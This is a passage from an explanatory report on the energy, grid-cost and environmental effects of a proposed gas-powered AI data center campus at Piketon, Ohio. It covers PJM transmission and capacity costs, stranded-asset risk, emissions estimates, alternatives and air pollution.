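- **Upgrades for a new power plant.** The plant's developer pays, according to PJM (2026).
- **Local projects**, which a utility plans for its own area. Customers in that utility's zone pay the whole cost.
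- **Regional projects.** For the highest-voltage lines, PJM spreads half of the cost over all its zones in proportion to peak demand. It charges the other half to the zones that a power-flow model identifies as benefiting most.

A new data center can require local and regional grid projects, and other customers share the cost of both. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 130 local projects that utilities in seven PJM states planned for data centers in 2024, at a cost of nearly $4.4 billion. Ohio had 37 of them, costing $1.3 billion.

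AEP's $156.6 million plan to connect an unnamed customer near Piketon may be an example. If that customer is SB Energy and the $4.2 billion does not already include this work, customers across AEP's zone could pay for part of it. Ohio's consumer advocate complained to federal regulators about local projects three years ago. It says AEP, FirstEnergy and other Ohio utilities have since planned more than $4.3 billion of them without adequate oversight, according to Howland (2026), in *Ohio ratepayer advocate urges FERC to resolve 3-year-old local transmission complaint*.

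Regional projects cause disputes between states. In January 2024, PJM proposed sharing the cost of $5 billion of lines planned mainly for data centers in Virginia. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents households, called this "fundamentally unfair to Maryland utility customers" because Virginia would get most of the benefit. FERC accepted the proposal that April in its *Order on Cost Allocation Report and Tariff Revisions* (2024).

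If the Piketon campus required $1 billion of regional upgrades to PJM's grid, these might cost customers $120 million a year. Half of that, spread over the 67 million people in PJM's region, would be about 90 cents per person per year. This is small for one project, but PJM's staff recommended $11.84 billion of upgrades to its board in February 2026 alone, according to PJM (2026).

FERC has begun to reexamine the rules, and in June 2026 it ordered PJM to justify how it provides transmission service to large customers. Consumer advocates from several states replied that the order leaves in place the rules that make households pay for data centers' transmission lines, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify ‘show cause’ order*.

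In *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026), an expert says that a local project is fairly easy to trace to one data center, but that it is harder to determine who benefits from a regional upgrade. Ohio's use of the State Agreement Approach makes this easier for the lines it covers, but it's unclear whether it will also cover every upgrade that PJM identifies in its study.

### How the capacity auction affects everyone

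Even if SB Energy pays for every power line, its project could still raise other customers' bills. PJM runs an auction to make sure that enough power plants will be available in a future year. Owners offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has what it needs. Every accepted plant receives the same price, usually that of the most expensive accepted offer. Utilities and retail suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers. One large new customer can therefore raise the price of capacity for everyone.

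The last column of the table comes from PJM's independent market monitor, which estimated what each auction would have cost without data centers. The household in the example uses 3 kilowatts when demand on the grid peaks.

| Year (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day | Yearly cost to the household | Share of total cost due to data centers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $32 | – |
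| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $296 | 63% |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $360 | 45% |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $365 | 40% |

Data centers account for about $23 billion of the $47 billion that the last three of these auctions cost. Plant closures and stricter rules on how much capacity a plant can be relied on to deliver in bad weather also raised costs. A temporary price cap held down the last two prices, so the falling percentages do not mean data centers had stopped straining the system. The next auction, for 2028–29, ended 6,831 MW short of PJM's target.

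### When would the campus raise prices?

It would be natural to compare the campus's 10 GW of demand with its 9.2 GW of plants and conclude that the rest of PJM has to find only 0.8 GW. The capacity market counts differently. PJM credits a plant only with what it can expect from it when supply is tight, which recently meant about 75 percent of full output for a combined-cycle plant and 60 percent for a simple-cycle plant with no backup fuel. For each gigawatt of peak demand, it requires about 0.93 GW of this credited capacity. So

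shortfall = 0.93 × campus demand − credited capacity of the plants.

If the first gas plant is simple cycle and the rest are combined cycle, the 9.2 GW would receive a credit of about 6.6 GW. At full demand the campus would need 9.3 GW, so other suppliers would have to provide 2.7 GW, more than three times the apparent gap.

In the next table, each gigawatt of shortfall raises the capacity price by an illustrative $20 per megawatt-day. Negative numbers mean the campus adds more than it takes.

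| Situation | Shortfall | Change in price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 800 MW, no gas plants | 0.7 GW | +$15 |
| First 800 MW, first gas plant open | −0.3 GW | −$6 |
| Nine buildings (5.3 GW), only the first gas plant | 3.9 GW | +$77 |
| Nine buildings, all 9.2 GW of plants | −1.7 GW | −$34 |
| All buildings (10 GW), all 9.2 GW of plants | 2.7 GW | +$53 |

In the 2027–28 auction, a price increase of $10 would have cost PJM's customers nearly $500 million. The first 800 MW of the campus could therefore cost them around $700 million a year if it opened without a gas plant. The buildings will probably open first, because they are due in 2028 and the first gas plant is unlikely to run before 2029.

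With all 9.2 GW of plants open, the campus would lower capacity prices only while its peak demand stayed below about 7.1 GW. The department's claim that the project will lower electricity costs across the region is therefore plausible for some years of the buildout, but probably wrong for a full campus. The 10.2 GW of plants in PJM's October filing would raise the limit to about 7.9 GW.

When the price is already at its cap, more demand cannot raise it, but does leave PJM with a smaller reserve and a higher risk of outages. In that case, new plants would reduce the shortage before they lowered prices.

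The best reply to this criticism is that OpenAI might otherwise rent as many computers elsewhere in PJM, without new power plants. A 10 GW data center with no generation would create a 9.3 GW shortfall. The Piketon plan is much better for other customers than that, even if it doesn't leave them better off than having no data center at all.

The campus could also raise other customers' bills through the hourly energy market. Sathe's "electron for an electron" is true over a year only if the campus uses no more electricity than the plants produce. At a capacity factor of 85 percent, 9.2 GW of plants would cover a campus that averaged 78 percent of its full 10 GW. The plants' owner may not want to run them all the time, however. With gas at $3.50 per million Btu, fuel for a simple-cycle plant costs about $35 per megawatt-hour. Whenever the grid price is lower than that, it is cheaper to shut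 the plant down and buy the campus's power from the grid, which would raise the price for everyone else in those hours.

### PJM's emergency purchase of capacity

PJM plans to fill its shortage with a one-time purchase called the Reliability Backstop Procurement. PJM would sign contracts of up to 15 years with new suppliers. The ordinary auction fixes the price for only one year, so the longer contracts would make new plants easier to finance. The idea came from the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states in January 2026.

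PJM filed its backstop auction plan with FERC in the summer. It said that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 and that the plan would succeed only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) describes the plan as one of several measures, along with curtailment rules and faster grid connections.

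On September 29, the day before PJM was due to start taking offers, FERC suspended the plan for five months. Howland reports in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026) that the commission approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. PJM says FERC "largely accepted" it.

PJM filed an amended proposal on October 29. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), PJM would accept offers from March 1 to 28, 2027, and publish the results on May 10. It would pay at most $555 per megawatt-day on average, two-thirds more than the latest capacity price in the table above. PJM would divide the cost among its zones based on how much large loads grow in each. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that state law then determines how suppliers pass the cost on to their customers. If Ohio did nothing, households in AEP's zone could pay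 for capacity needed because of data centers.

Could the Piketon plants sell into this purchase? Power Magazine suggested in February that it would offer projects like this one a new way to get long-term contracts. The money would certainly help. With a credit of 60 percent, the first gas plant could earn up to

1,062 MW × $555 × 365 ≈ $215 million a year,

or $3.2 billion over 15 years. That is about half of what the plant would cost at the project's average price per kilowatt.

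But the purchase is for a shortage that starts in June 2028, and the plant's earliest plausible opening is September of that year. The plant may not have its permits when suppliers submit their offers. The purchase may also be much smaller than planned. Utilities have cut their forecasts of large loads, and Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need as little as 630 MW instead of 6,800 MW. The first gas plant's credited capacity alone is more than 630 MW.

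Selling the gas plants' capacity through the emergency purchase would also conflict with the promise. PJM would subtract capacity that large customers have already secured through their own contracts from the amount it buys, so that nobody pays for it twice. If the plants are the campus's own supply, their owner shouldn't be able to sell the same capacity to PJM. If the owner does, customers across PJM's zones will help pay for the plants, and SB Energy can no longer say that the campus brought its own power.

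### Who loses if the demand doesn't come?

A stranded asset is one that its owner can no longer use profitably before it has paid for itself. The commitments behind the Piketon project end at different times:

| Commitment or asset | Typical or maximum length |
| --- | --- |
| AEP Ohio's minimum payments | 12 years |
| Contract from PJM's emergency purchase | 15 years |
| OpenAI's lease | 20 years |
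| Gas plants | 30 to 40 years |
| Transmission lines | 40 years or more |

Critics raised this risk as soon as the project became public. Eric Gimon, a senior fellow at the policy research group Energy Innovation, told Kowalski that if demand fell short, Ohio would be left with "stranded assets intended to use expensive fuel". He argued that solar panels and batteries are less risky because an owner can move them, while a gas plant also depends on its pipeline. Kowalski adds that other customers may have to pay for overbuilding if technology companies need less power than they forecast. In May, Gearino (2026) also found in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* that analysts saw more potential pitfalls than promise.

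A 35-year plant with a 20-year lease can repay its lenders if it earns enough during the lease, and then sell power to the grid at whatever price it gets. The greater risk is that OpenAI, the only announced tenant, stops paying early, say in year 5, or never fills the buildings. AI computing is getting cheaper very quickly, and it's hard to say whether that will increase or reduce the demand for power.

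If the plants lost money under the ownership now on record, most of the loss would fall on Japanese taxpayers, who back both the state loans and the insurance on the private loans. The US government would probably own the plants through a special company and would lose its share of the earnings. Ohio households would not be the first to lose money, and other electricity customers might even benefit for a while, because the owner would have several gigawatts to sell cheaply.

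AEP Ohio would own the lines, and a utility can normally recover approved spending from its remaining customers. Marc Reitter, AEP Ohio's president, said in March that his team had developed a plan that protects ratepayers from the cost of the new infrastructure. Whether it does depends on how much SB Energy pays in advance and what security it provides. SB Energy had about $1 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of September, so an unsecured promise to pay $4.2 billion would not be worth much if it went bankrupt.

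Customers can end up paying for a power plant's losses even when a private company or the federal government owns it. The two coal plants that supplied the enrichment plant lost their main customer when enrichment ended. They kept running, and in 2019 Ohio's legislature made electricity customers across the state subsidize them. Customers paid hundreds of millions of dollars before a new law ended the subsidy in 2025. Also in 2025, the Department of Energy ordered an old power plant in Pennsylvania to stay open past its planned closing date, and FERC let PJM charge the cost to customers throughout its region. If the gas plants at Piketon lost money, a future legislature or administration could decide to keep them open at customers' expense too.

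## How much would the gas plants emit?

The gas plants would probably emit about 26 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year at a capacity factor of 85 percent. The James H. Miller Jr. coal plant in Alabama, one of the country's largest emitters, released about 16.6 million tons in 2023. In early 2026, analysts made lower estimates, mainly because they assumed that every plant would be efficient and run less. Federal rules no longer require new gas plants to capture carbon, but a weaker standard still in force could restrict the first gas plant.

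### From heat rate to tons of carbon dioxide

Burning gas releases about 53 kilograms (117 pounds) of carbon dioxide per million Btu, so emissions per megawatt-hour depend only on the heat rate:

- Combined cycle: 6.4 million Btu × 53 kg ≈ 340 kg, or 0.34 metric tons
- Simple cycle: 10 million Btu × 53 kg ≈ 530 kg, or 0.53 metric tons

At full output all year, 9.2 GW of combined-cycle plants would generate 80.6 TWh and emit about 27 million metric tons. The table gives the result for other designs and capacity factors, in millions of metric tons a year.

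| Design | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All combined cycle | 16.4 | 23.3 | 27.4 |
| First gas plant simple cycle, the rest combined cycle | 18.2 | 25.8 | 30.3 |
| All simple cycle | 25.6 | 36.3 | 42.7 |

The middle row seems most likely, because SB Energy's July posters included a large turbine for a combined-cycle system. If the developers build the 10.2 GW in PJM's October filing, the extra gigawatt would add about 2.5 million tons a year at 85 percent of capacity.

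Three outside groups estimated the plants' emissions in the weeks after the February announcement. BloombergNEF, a research firm, calculated 19.4 million metric tons for typical combined-cycle plants at a capacity factor of 65 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump-Backed Ohio Gas Plant Could Become Biggest US Power Polluter* (2026). That is 0.37 tons per megawatt-hour, or a heat rate of about 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which is normal for existing plants but high for a new one. The Rhodium Group, another research firm, estimated 16.2 million tons, and Kowalski reports that Energy Innovation estimated more than 20 million. If the plants emit 0.34 tons per megawatt-hour, Rhodium's figure implies a capacity factor of 59 percent and Energy Innovation's implies at least 73 percent.

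The estimates differ mostly in how much they assume the plants would run. Rhodium's figure implies that they would run about as much as the average efficient American gas plant. That was a reasonable guess in February, before anyone had named a tenant, but it is probably too low for plants that supply AI data centers day and night.

American power plants emit roughly 1.4 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Insurance Journal reports that their emissions rose 3.6 percent in 2025, or about 50 million tons. The Piketon plants could add about half as much as that increase.

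### Why is the figure for the first gas plant so high?

Oil & Gas Watch puts the first gas plant's greenhouse gas emissions at 9 million tons a year. These are probably short tons of 2,000 pounds, the unit American permits use, so the total would be about 8.2 million metric tons. The article's comparison with 1.9 million cars and trucks is also consistent with short tons.

A total this high suggests simple-cycle turbines, given the heat rate calculated earlier. It is also a permit maximum, which is normally based on full output all year. At a capacity factor of 85 percent, the plant might emit about 7 million metric tons.

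Other equipment could add only a little. For example, if the application also covered 800 MW of diesel generators that ran for 100 hours a year, they would generate 80,000 megawatt-hours and emit about 57,000 metric tons, less than 1 percent of the total.

If the developers built all 9.2 GW this way, the permit maximum would be 42 to 44 million metric tons, more than twice the outside estimates. This could happen if large turbines stay scarce and SoftBank's affiliate keeps choosing machines it can install quickly.

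Other developers are also choosing engines and simple-cycle turbines, which make up nearly half of the gas generation planned for American data centers, according to Global Energy Monitor figures in Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) counts 74 plants for data centers, with 143 GW of capacity and nearly 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That is 4.6 million tons per gigawatt, compared with 5.1 to 5.3 million for the first gas plant at Piketon. The Environmental Integrity Project also publishes Oil & Gas Watch, so the two figures probably come from similar methods.

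The group's national total equals about 40 percent of current power plant emissions. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) puts the increase at 20 percent, half as much. The difference is probably partly because plants rarely run at the maximum their permits allow and developers will cancel some of them.

### How much would methane leaks add?

Natural gas is mostly methane, and some of it escapes from wells, compressors and pipelines before it reaches a power plant. Eric Gimon of Energy Innovation told Kowalski that these leaks could add about 26 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, which happens to equal the estimate above for carbon dioxide from the plants themselves. If he is right, the leaks would double the project's effect on the climate.

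Carbon dioxide equivalent is the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming as a given amount of another greenhouse gas over a chosen period. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down after about a decade. A ton of methane from fossil fuels causes as much warming as about 82.5 tons of carbon dioxide over 20 years, and about 30 tons over 100 years.

The Ohio Gas Association's estimate of 1.2 Bcf a day comes to 438 Bcf a year. A billion cubic feet of methane weighs about 19,200 metric tons, so the plants would use about 8.4 million tons a year. The leak rate behind the claim is then

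26 ÷ (82.5 × 8.4) ≈ 3.8 percent on the 20-year measure, or

26 ÷ (29.8 × 8.4) ≈ 10.4 percent on the 100-year measure.

Gimon presumably used the 20-year measure, because a 10 percent leak rate would be far above what researchers have found in any major American gas field. The claim may imply a leak rate even higher than 3.8 percent. Burning 1.2 Bcf a day would release 24 million tons of carbon dioxide, but Energy Innovation's rough figure is 20 million. At 20 million tons, the plants would burn only 1 Bcf a day, and the implied leak rate would be 4.5 percent.

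Aircraft measurements in Appalachia have mostly found lower leak rates, around 1 percent of production or less. The main reason is that modern shale wells there produce a lot of gas for each piece of equipment that can leak. However, a 2015 aircraft survey of southwestern Pennsylvania and northern West Virginia found a rate of almost 4 percent, with a wide margin of error. Old conventional wells can lose a large share of their gas, but they produce little, and a new plant's gas would come mainly from newer wells.

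The next table shows what different leak rates would add to the plants' emissions at 1.2 Bcf a day, in millions of metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Leak rate | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7 | 2.5 |
| 2.3% (a 2018 estimate for the whole country) | 16 | 6 |
| 4% | 28 | 10 |

Gimon's estimate is probably high. With Appalachian gas, leaks would more likely add about 7 million tons on the 20-year measure. That would still equal nearly 30 percent of the carbon dioxide from burning the same gas.

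### Would the plants replace coal?

Coal plants emit about 1 metric ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Replacing coal with a combined-cycle gas plant cuts carbon dioxide by about two-thirds, and a simple-cycle plant cuts it by almost half. Supporters of new gas plants often point out that American power plant emissions fell for years partly because gas replaced coal. Gas leaks reduce the benefit. If 4 percent of the gas escaped, a simple-cycle plant would cause more warming than coal over 20 years, at 1.14 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour. If 1 percent escaped, it would emit about 0.68 tons.

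But the Piketon plants would mostly serve new demand. SB Energy describes them in its federal permitting notice as gas generation "to balance data center power demand". Nathalie Limandibhratha, a BloombergNEF analyst, told Bloomberg that they were more likely to meet growing demand than to displace coal. According to Insurance Journal, which carried the story, rising demand in PJM's region was already keeping some coal plants open longer than analysts had expected.

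Surplus power could still displace some coal. If the plants run at 85 percent of capacity and emit 25.8 million tons a year, they could offset those emissions by sending 25.8 TWh a year to the grid, or 38 percent of their output, provided every megawatt-hour replaced one from coal. In practice, some of the surplus would replace gas, so the plants would need to export more. But a full campus would leave little or no surplus to export.

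Net emissions could be lower in the early years if a combined-cycle plant opened before the buildings it was meant for. With 1.5 GW to spare, it could send about 11 TWh to the grid in a year, which would cut emissions by about 7 million tons if all of it replaced coal. If the buildings open first, emissions would be higher because the campus would draw on PJM's existing plants, some of which burn coal.

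What would happen without the gas plants matters just as much. There are at least three possibilities:

- **OpenAI does without the computers.** Then the gas plants' emissions are entirely additional.
- **The campus opens anyway and draws on the grid.** Existing plants would run more. Combined-cycle plants at Piketon would probably be cleaner than those, but simple-cycle plants might not be. If the extra grid power came from ordinary gas plants at 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour and from coal, a simple-cycle plant would lower emissions only if coal supplied more than about 22 percent of it.
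- **OpenAI rents computers elsewhere.** Many of the competing campuses plan to burn gas too, so the net effect could be small. It would be larger if the alternative were a site with plenty of wind or solar power.

The last possibility is the best argument that the project adds less than 26 million tons to the world's emissions, but it assumes somebody would build the same amount of computing anyway. The Piketon plan has $33 billion in promised Japanese funding, and it's unlikely that every rival site could get that much.

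### Could something else supply the power?

In February, 29 environmental and advocacy groups urged Japan not to finance fossil fuel projects in the United States. The obvious alternatives for Piketon are solar power with batteries, nuclear power, and gas with carbon capture. The table shows roughly what it would take to generate 68.5 TWh a year, which is the output of 9.2 GW of capacity at an 85 percent capacity factor.

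| Source | Carbon dioxide a year | Rough construction cost | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas plants as planned | 26 million tons | $33 billion | Emissions, fuel price |
| Gas with 90% capture | 2.6 million tons | $50 billion | Carbon storage |
| Solar and batteries | None in operation | $85 billion | Winter, land |
| Nuclear | None in operation | $135 billion | Construction time |

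Only the first cost is an announced one. The others are illustrative, and the assumptions behind them follow.

Generating 68.5 TWh a year from solar would take about 39 GW of panels, because an Ohio solar farm averages about 20 percent of its maximum output. At 7 acres per megawatt, the panels would cover about 430 square miles, almost the area of Pike County, though they could be built anywhere in the region. Supplying the average load of 7.8 GW through a 15-hour winter night would take about 117 GWh of batteries. At $1.4 million per megawatt of solar and $250 per kilowatt-hour of storage, the panels and batteries would cost about $85 billion.

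The difference in lifetime cost is smaller than it looks in the table. Fuel for combined-cycle plants would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year at the gas prices discussed earlier, or $45 billion to $60 billion over 30 years. Gas is probably still cheaper, because owners pay for the fuel later and batteries wear out in less than 30 years. Ohio's solar panels also produce less than half as much in December as in June, which is a harder problem than cost. Batteries that last one night can't make up for several dark weeks, so a solar-powered campus would still need a lot of backup from the grid or gas.

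The Commerce Department made this case for the gas plants in February, describing the project as "reliable, large‑scale, dispatchable energy", according to Power Magazine. Dispatchable means operators can turn the supply up when they need it.

Dennis Wamsted, the energy analyst who doubted that anyone would build the gas plants at this size, told Kowalski that renewables and storage can connect to the grid much more quickly than gas plants. SB Energy has experience with solar, and its 900 MW Orion complex in Texas serves a Google data center. Doing the same in Ohio is difficult because a 2021 state law lets counties block large wind and solar farms, and regulators have rejected others over local objections. Canary Media's *Ohio OKs gas plant for data centers despite local voter backlash* reports fresh criticism of the state's different treatment of gas and renewables after one of November's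 gas plant approvals.

A more modest use of solar would be to save fuel. Five gigawatts of panels would generate about 8.8 TWh a year, so the gas plants could burn less when the sun shone and still be available in winter. This would cut emissions by 3 million tons a year if the solar power replaced combined-cycle output, or by 4.6 million if it replaced simple-cycle output. It would also protect OpenAI from high gas prices, but neither SB Energy nor SoftBank has announced such a plan for Piketon.

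**Nuclear power** suits a load that never stops, and Oklo already plans a 1.2 GW nuclear plant in Pike County for Meta. At a capacity factor of 90 percent, the plant would generate about 9.5 TWh a year, about 14 percent of what the gas plants would. Oklo expects to have the first reactors running around 2030 and the full plant in 2034. Those dates are uncertain because the company has never operated a commercial reactor.

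The last large reactors built in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, took more than a decade and cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW. Nearly 9 GW at that price would cost about $135 billion. Later reactors could be cheaper, but nuclear power seems unlikely to replace the gas plants before the mid-2030s. It could replace some of them later, when the first turbines are due for expensive overhauls.

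**Carbon capture** would keep the gas plants and remove most of their carbon dioxide. The exhaust passes through a liquid that absorbs the carbon dioxide. Heating the liquid releases the carbon dioxide, and a pipeline carries it to a deep rock formation for permanent storage. The process uses steam and electricity, which would reduce a combined-cycle plant's output by perhaps 12 percent, so the developers would need about 10.5 GW of plants to deliver 9.2 GW. The cost in the table includes this extra capacity, plus $1,200 per kilowatt for the capture equipment.

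About 24 million tons of carbon dioxide a year would then need to be stored. The public plans for Piketon include no carbon dioxide pipeline or storage wells, and federal permits for storage wells can take years. Capture also suits the first gas plant poorly, because a simple-cycle plant has very hot exhaust and no steam system. However, a federal tax credit pays $85 per ton stored, or about $2 billion a year, which might cover much of the cost.

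The main dispute over federal carbon rules has been whether carbon capture is ready. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) argues that it is not available at the scale and pace needed. Two environmental groups, the Clean Air Task Force and the Natural Resources Defense Council (CATF and NRDC, 2025), disagree, arguing in their comments on the repeal that tests on a diverted part of a plant's exhaust are routine and count as evidence that 90 percent capture works. One gas plant in Massachusetts captured carbon dioxide from part of its exhaust for more than a decade, starting in 1991. But no American gas plant captures most of its emissions at anything like the size planned for Piketon. The chemistry is well established, but building capture equipment for 9 GW of gas power by 2032 would be a very big step.

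### What carbon rules apply now?

In April 2024, EPA adopted a rule requiring new gas plants that run most of the time to control 90 percent of their carbon pollution by 2032, according to EPA's *Carbon Pollution Standards for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* (2024). On September 14, 2026, EPA repealed that requirement and most of the rest of the rule. The repeal took effect on November 16, according to a list of related rules in PRIA's *South Point Turbines Get EPA Upgrade Green Light* (2025).

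EPA repealed some emissions rules but only proposed to end the efficiency-based standards for new gas turbines. It took comments on that proposal until November 2. *EPA Emissions Repeal Reshapes Power Rules* (Jones, 2026) stresses that proposed repeals have no effect until the agency issues a final rule, so these standards still apply as of early December.

Under the 2024 rule, a new turbine that sells more than 40 percent of its potential output may emit at most 800 to 900 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, depending on its size. The limit is 1,170 pounds for a turbine that sells between 20 and 40 percent. If the repeal left these limits in place, a good combined-cycle plant, which emits about 750 pounds, would meet the stricter one. The first gas plant, at around 1,160 pounds, would meet only the looser one, so it could sell no more than 40 percent of its potential output. That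 is an average of about 700 MW, too little to run the first 800 MW of data centers.

The developer could avoid this limit in several ways. EPA could finish the repeal before the plant opens, and quite likely will if the plant opens in 2029. SoftBank's affiliate could also add the steam stage sooner. And the rule concerns electricity that a plant sells, so the limit may depend on how the plant delivers power to the campus. EPA expects the proposed repeal to save only $370 million over 20 years, compared with up to $310 billion for the repeal it has completed. It evidently thinks the remaining standards restrict very few plants, though a simple-cycle plant that runs day and night would be one of them.

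EPA defends the proposal by arguing that Congress never authorized it to regulate power plants to address climate change. In February 2026, it reached the same conclusion about cars and trucks. EPA also says in its fact sheet that even eliminating all carbon dioxide from American power plants would have no meaningful effect on the global climate. Those plants produce nearly 4 percent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, more than most countries do. By EPA's reasoning, almost no single source would be worth regulating, even though all the sources together cause the warming.

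The power industry supports at least part of the change. Rachael Marsh of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, backed the repeal of the standards based on carbon capture (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026, *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards*). States and cities are fighting it in court.

These cases create a long-term risk for the owner of the Piketon plants. If a court restores the 2024 rule, the plants would still count as new, and the larger ones might have to capture 90 percent of their carbon or run much less. A future administration could also write a new rule, although sources told CBS News that EPA's position could prevent that (*EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants*). Ohio has no carbon limit or carbon price for power plants. A plant that opens in 2030 and runs for 30 years will operate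 through many changes of government, so the Japanese lenders have good reason to ask who would pay for capture equipment.

### Air pollution near the plants

Gas plants also emit pollutants that harm people's health directly. Oil & Gas Watch puts the initial phase at nearly 2,400 tons a year of "criteria" pollutants, the ones for which the United States has national air quality limits, and the substances that form them. They include:

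- Nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog
- Fine particles, which can pass from the lungs into the blood
- Carbon monoxide
- Volatile organic compounds, which also help form smog
- Sulfur dioxide, though gas contains very little sulfur

Oil & Gas Watch does not break the total down by pollutant. A gas expansion at Plant Bowen in Georgia gives an idea of the likely mix. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) lists that project's potential emissions, taken from the state's draft permit, along with more than 11 million tons of greenhouse gases. The last column applies the same proportions to 2,400 tons.

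| Pollutant | Plant Bowen expansion, tons a year | First Piketon plant with the same mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon monoxide | 1,048 | 800 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 828 | 630 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 651 | 500 |
| Particles | 464 | 355 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 143 | 110 |

The real split could be quite different, because Piketon's turbines are probably smaller and less efficient. But the total per unit of fuel burned is similar, so 2,400 tons is believable.

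Burners that mix gas and air evenly keep the flame cooler, so less nitrogen oxide forms. In selective catalytic reduction, operators then spray ammonia into the exhaust, and a catalyst helps it turn most of the remaining nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The federal nitrogen oxide limit for large, heavily used turbines is 5 parts per million (ppm) with a catalyst, according to ALL4's *U.S. EPA Finalizes Combustion Turbine NSPS Revisions*. Efficient large turbines that run no more than 45 percent of the time may emit 25 ppm without one.

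At full output all year, the first gas plant would burn about 153 trillion Btu of gas. That would produce about 1,400 tons of nitrogen oxides at the 5 ppm limit (0.018 pounds per million Btu) and about 7,000 tons at 25 ppm. The higher figure is nearly three times the total for all the pollutants together. The application's figures must therefore be based on catalysts or something equally effective, unless they are based on far fewer running hours for these pollutants than for greenhouse gases.

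That is reassuring, because the national standard might not require catalysts on all the turbines. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* explains that EPA requires them only on new, large turbines with a capacity factor above 45 percent. A turbine counts as large if it burns more than 850 million Btu an hour, which produces about 85 MW in simple cycle. The smallest model on SB Energy's posters, the LM2500, produces about 35 MW. The Environmental Defense Fund criticized the rule as weaker in some respects than the 2006 standards.

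Ohio EPA can set stricter limits in the air permit. In areas that meet national air standards, the Clean Air Act requires a large new source to use the best affordable control technology. For gas turbines that run day and night, this usually means a catalyst. The applicant must also use a computer model to show that its emissions won't push the surrounding air over the national standards.

Gimon's estimate of 300 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for all 9.2 GW looks low. If the first gas plant emits about 630 tons a year, it would exceed the low end of that range by itself. If the rest of the site's gas plants were like the first, the total would be about 3,300 tons. Efficient combined-cycle plants with good catalysts could keep it closer to 2,000. The data centers' emergency generators would add to either total when they run.

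Much of the pollution would travel a long way before it came down, especially from tall stacks. People near the plants would still be exposed to some of it, and to dust and diesel exhaust during years of construction. About 54 percent of residents within three miles are low-income, according to EPA screening data in Oil & Gas Watch, which generally means their household earns less than twice the federal poverty level. About 30 percent of Americans are low-income by that measure. Poorer residents often have less access to health care and find it harder to move away.

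Pike County has the ninth-highest cancer rate of Ohio's 88 counties, according to state health department figures cited by Oil & Gas Watch. Many residents link that ranking to the old uranium plant, but a county ranking can't show what caused the cancers. Smoking, income, jobs and access to screening all affect the rate. Chance also matters, because a few cases more or less could change a small county's rank considerably. At a typical rate of 500 new cases per 100,000 people, Pike County's 27,000 residents would have about 135 cases a year, and random variation alone would often move that by a dozen.

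The ranking is even weaker evidence of what the gas plants would do, since their main pollutants differ from the radioactive and chemical contamination at the enrichment site. It is still a reason for caution, because people who already have cancer or heart and lung disease are more vulnerable to fine particles. A model used only to test whether the air meets national limits doesn't account for the health of the people breathing it.

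### Wetlands

Oil & Gas Watch reports that the complex would take up nearly 14 acres of wetlands on a 1,501-acre site. That is less than 1 percent of the site, and the wetlands figure may be out of date because SB Energy has since cut the area in its wetlands application. Even small wetlands hold back floodwater, filter farm runoff and give frogs and salamanders a place to breed. Regulators usually make a developer restore or pay for more acres of wetland than it fills, but the replacement can be miles away, where it doesn't reduce flooding or support wildlife near Piketon.
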